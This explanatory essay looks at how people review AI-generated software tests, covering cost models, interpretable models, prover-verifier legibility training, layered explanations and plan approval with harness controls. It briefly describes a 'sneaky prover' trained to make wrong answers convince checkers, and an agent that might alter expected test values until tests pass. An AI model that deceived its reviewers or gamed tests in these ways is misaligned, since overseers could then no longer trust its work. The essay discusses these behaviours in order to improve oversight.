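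Scores can become miscalibrated when the supplier updates the model or when the team begins testing an unfamiliar kind of software. They can also be right on average but wrong for one group of outputs, such as tests for a new payment module. The remedy is to review a random sample of the outputs scored as safe. The auditor's rule is that finding no errors in n cases suggests an error rate below about 3/n, so a sample of 200 tests with no errors would show that the rate among these outputs is probably below the 1.5% threshold. At €10 per test, the review costs €2,000, compared with a saving of nearly €8,000 on every 1,000 tests. If the auditor recognises only half of the errors, the sample has to be 400 tests.

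Selective review also changes the reviewer's work. In the example with accurate scores, 23% of the tests that reach the reviewer are wrong, compared with 5% before, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert. But these tests were difficult for the system and may be difficult for people too. The reviewer's catch rate could therefore rise above or fall below the assumed 50%.

A risk score estimates whether the AI is wrong, which doesn't settle whether a person would notice. Learning to defer is a method that considers both. Developers train a system on past cases that include the reviewers' decisions as well as the right answers, and the system learns to pass on the cases where a person is likely to improve the result. An invented comparison of two groups of tests shows why this can lead to different choices:

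| | Currency rounding | Login |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that are wrong | 10% | 4% |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 5% | 80% |
| Harm prevented per review | €10.00 | €64.00 |
| Cost per review | €14.50 | €14.80 |

A risk score would send this reviewer the currency tests first, although the reviewer doesn't know the rounding rules and would catch almost no errors in them. A system that has learned to defer would send the login tests instead. The currency tests still need review, because each carries an expected harm of €200. The team should find someone who knows the rules or stop generating those tests.

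Learning to defer needs records of how reviewers decided cases whose correct answers later became known, and few testing teams have these. The records also reflect particular people at a particular workload. If the login specialist leaves or has to review twice as many tests, the system will keep sending cases based on an outdated catch rate.

### Accuracy and interpretable models

People often conflate three trade-offs when they discuss the downsides of explanations, but the evidence for each is different. A model that people can read might be less accurate than one they can't. An answer that people can check might be less likely to be right. A complete explanation might take too long to read.

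In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that the first conflict is often absent. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. For structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or how many authors a file has, Rudin finds that complex models and much simpler ones often show no significant difference in performance.

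One of Rudin's examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But when the researchers could understand a model's results, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved performance significantly. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset can't measure this benefit of readable models.

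Another example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes is equally accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of the items, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake, and a judge who sees only the score can't tell which forms are affected.

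Rudin also argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in places, because a perfect one could replace the black box. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives unless they prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Under that rule, black boxes would rarely if ever make such decisions.

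Later evidence supports a weaker version of the argument. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate but interpretable ones came fairly close. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared interpretable models, focusing on generalised additive models, which learn a separate curve for each input and add the results. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider that comparison strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

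Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Two methods were usually best at predicting numbers, including the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a modern additive model. No method was reliably best at sorting cases into categories, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which method would be. A team therefore can't rule out interpretable models after trying only one. The methods that search for especially small models took significantly longer to train. All 16 methods were interpretable, so the study doesn't measure how far they fall behind black-box models.

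That gap varies greatly between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven of them using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.701, and XGBoost, a widely used black box, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. The paper's own network, which it classes as fully interpretable, scored 0.955 on the second dataset. Much of the gap on that dataset therefore came from the choice of logistic regression.

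Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables and then apply to new ones, now lead the main rankings. A tuned neural network called RealMLP topped the first ranking from *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, but is 21st in the later edition that *TabAbax* (2026) reports. *TabAbax* also reports that on the 98 classification datasets of a second benchmark, the leading model won 81% of its comparisons with other models, and the best linear entry won 29%. On 44 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the figures were 87% and 17%.

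These rankings are the best evidence against the claim that simple models usually do as well, but they have limits. The developers of one of the ranked models published the rankings. A win counts the same whether the difference is small or large. The second benchmark includes no EBMs, so it shows only that linear models lag behind, not that all interpretable models do. The rankings also don't capture what happened in New York, where people improved the data after reading the model.

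Some models that researchers class as interpretable are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that EBMs and similar models can learn such irregular shapes for pairs of inputs that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike restricts the shape for each pair to one smooth hump. On six benchmarks, the restricted models came close to the accuracy of the more complicated ones, with a trade-off between accuracy and the number of components someone has to inspect. So even when interpretable models seem to match black boxes in accuracy, there can still be a trade-off between accuracy and the time a person needs to check the model.

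A team can estimate how much accuracy it can give up for a readable model. If a black box is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, 25 errors in 1,000 cases take effect. A readable model that is wrong in 6% of cases does slightly better if reviewers catch 60% of its errors, since 24 take effect. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers would have to catch 75% to match the black box. The team would have to measure the catch rate with each model, because people who can read a model don't necessarily notice its mistakes.

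For a defect predictor or a credit score, it is sensible to train an interpretable model first and use a black box only if the measured performance gap justifies it. This approach doesn't work for an LLM that writes tests, because no short list of rules can do the same job. Developers can still try to make its answers easier to check.

### Accuracy and checkable answers

Training a model only for right answers can make its solutions harder to check, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution then became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's summary,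 *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), these reviewers made nearly twice as many errors as with less optimised solutions.

The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a verifier that had used about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
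2. The prover received instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned a reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that did.

The next verifier trained on both old and new solutions, so a trick that had worked once tended to stop working. Without this retraining, a model rewarded only for convincing the verifier could learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

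People were about as good at judging the helpful prover's final solutions as those from before training, and the prover became much more accurate. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

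Whether clearer explanations justify a loss of accuracy depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. A model with 80% accuracy gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, and one with 60% accuracy gives 400. If a reviewer catches half of the first model's errors, 100 take effect. To keep the number at 100 with the second model, the reviewer would have to catch three quarters of its errors, and the team would then have 300 rejected wrong answers to replace instead of 100. When someone can easily verify the result by other means, such as running a program, the more accurate model may be the better choice.

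The size of the verifier also mattered. Training became unstable and the prover was weak when the verifier was ten times smaller. A verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy, but people found the solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that different settings might have changed these results. Their training also required a known correct answer to every problem, which testing teams often lack, and it used grade-school mathematics, which is far easier than deciding what a program should do in an undocumented case.

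Training also produced a sneaky prover, whose wrong solutions became subtler and harder for people to spot. The researchers warn that the human test of this had design flaws. If the result is right, such a model could supply realistic errors to plant when testing reviewers, and these are otherwise hard to write. The result would also show that a company could use much the same method to make wrong answers more convincing.

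Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and it must keep the solver's answer. On a similar set of school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model that Kim and Lee trained with a method similar to the one Kirchner and colleagues used in 2024 was right only 22.3% of the time. That loss is far larger than Kirchner and colleagues found, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of using two models. Kim and Lee suggest that the single model may also have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

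Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, which 99.8% did. Keeping the answer is different from giving the real reason for it, and the translator writes its argument after the answer already exists. The solver's answer was wrong for 43% of the problems. The training penalises a convincing argument for a wrong answer, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could spot the errors. Their result shows that the accuracy loss is avoidable, but not whether the translations help a reviewer.

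Newer reasoning models show a similar tension without any such training. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 public models, gave small models increasing portions of each text, and recorded how often the small models then solved the problem. Texts from more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness.

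The relationship does not always hold, since Kimi-K2-Thinking was joint third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The readers were also small models, not people, and every text in this part of the study led to a right answer. A text that helps a small model continue towards the right answer may not help a person notice a wrong one. The study does suggest why a busy reviewer would seldom choose the most helpful texts. Several of the models that helped most wrote thousands of words, often repeating themselves and changing approach, while those that wrote short, tidy texts tended to leave out steps that a weaker reader needed.

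### Completeness and reading time

A complete explanation may be useless to someone with two minutes to decide. Akbarova and colleagues limited their explanations to 150 characters, partly because each participant had to rate 20 of them, but several participants wanted more detail. A layered explanation avoids imposing one length on everybody by starting with a short part and letting readers open further parts when they need them.

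The cost model applies to each layer separately. The next table uses invented gains and assumed costs of €1 per minute of a reviewer's time and €2,000 per wrong output.

| Layer | Reading time | Added to catch rate | Pays if error probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case in which the test should fail | 30 seconds | 0.10 | 0.25% |
| The requirement and the source of the expected value | 3 minutes | 0.10 | 1.5% |
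| A full log of the agent's work | 20 minutes | 0.05 | 20% |

The first layer is justified for nearly every reviewed test, but the third is rarely justified unless something already looks wrong or the harm is much greater. This fits the practice Stolze and Strässle describe, which requires line-by-line understanding for a database migration but not for a prototype.

The weakness of layered explanations is that readers decide whether to continue after reading the first layer. A fluent summary will satisfy them most in the cases where they need to read further. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people given an explanation opened fewer of the documents behind it. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, but a reviewer who reads a summary that omits the one doubtful assumption has no reason to look for it.

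Tool designers can reduce this risk in two ways. They can put whatever is most likely to expose a fault, such as an unsettled question or an awkward input, in the first layer and leave the general description for later. They can also use the risk score or the potential harm to determine which layers a reviewer must open, instead of letting reviewers stop when they feel satisfied. However, reviewers can still click through a required page without reading it.

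### Ways to spend reviewers' time

Better explanations are only one use of a limited number of reviewing hours. An organisation can also change what people review.

| Method | What the person reviews | What the organisation gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approving plans | One plan in place of many actions | Control over how the agent carries it out |
| Automated checks first | Only what passes the checks | A person's view of rejected work, and practice with simple errors |
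| Sampling | A random share, often afterwards | The chance to stop most individual errors |

A plan gives the reviewer a decision worth thinking about, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, although partly for reasons of taste. Approving 100 actions at 30 seconds each takes a developer 50 minutes, whereas reading the plan properly might take ten. But a plan to "run the tests and fix any failures" doesn't show whether the agent will correct the code or change the expected values until the tests pass. Similarly, a developer who reviews only a list of goals for generated tests would notice a missing goal but not a wrong expected value.

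Plan approval is therefore much safer if software keeps the agent from departing from the plan. In *AI-driven Software Development*, Mandl and Mandl (2026) use "harness" to mean everything that connects a model to a project, including tool access, permissions, logs and the points where people make decisions. A harness could let the agent edit source files under an approved plan but stop it from editing expected values. An architect interviewed by Stolze and Strässle uses additional AI agents to watch for departures from the intended direction. Stolze and Strässle also describe developers who watch the work themselves and interrupt early, which uses up some of the time saved by approving the plan.

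Automated checks take almost no effort to repeat. The teams in Stolze and Strässle's study use them to run tests and to find duplicated code, misused dependencies and violations of the software's intended structure. Any of these problems can stop a build before a person sees it.

Good automated checks can make it uneconomic to review every remaining test. Suppose they remove 40 of the 50 wrong tests in a batch of 1,000 and no right ones. Only 10 of the remaining 960 tests are wrong, or about 1%, which is below the threshold. Reviewing all 960 would cost about €14,350 and prevent €10,000 of harm. Yet the 10 wrong tests, which no existing rule detects, could still do €20,000 of damage. If the team knows that eight of them are probably among 100 tests of undocumented behaviour, reviewing just those 100 costs about €1,460 and prevents €8,000 of harm. Automated checks therefore work best when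 the team also has a good way of choosing which tests to review next.

A check can also point out a possible fault and leave the decision to the reviewer. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. In the cost model, the critiques raised c. They might also raise f, because a plausible criticism of a sound test could lead the reviewer to reject it. A team that tries this should measure both c and f.

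Sampling is useful mainly for what it reveals about the outputs that nobody reviews. It prevents little harm directly, because reviewing a random 5% of outputs before they take effect stops about 5% of the errors that a full review would stop. If 5% of a generator's tests are wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, a sample of 50 tests has about a 72% chance of revealing at least one error. The team can then look for the same mistake elsewhere, correct the generator or lower the threshold for review.

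Auditing a sample works for tests that the team can later withdraw, provided somebody acts on what the sample shows. It would be a poor way to supervise an agent that can delete a production database, because the data would be gone by the time the auditor drew that case. Such actions are rare enough in most projects that a person can read each one.
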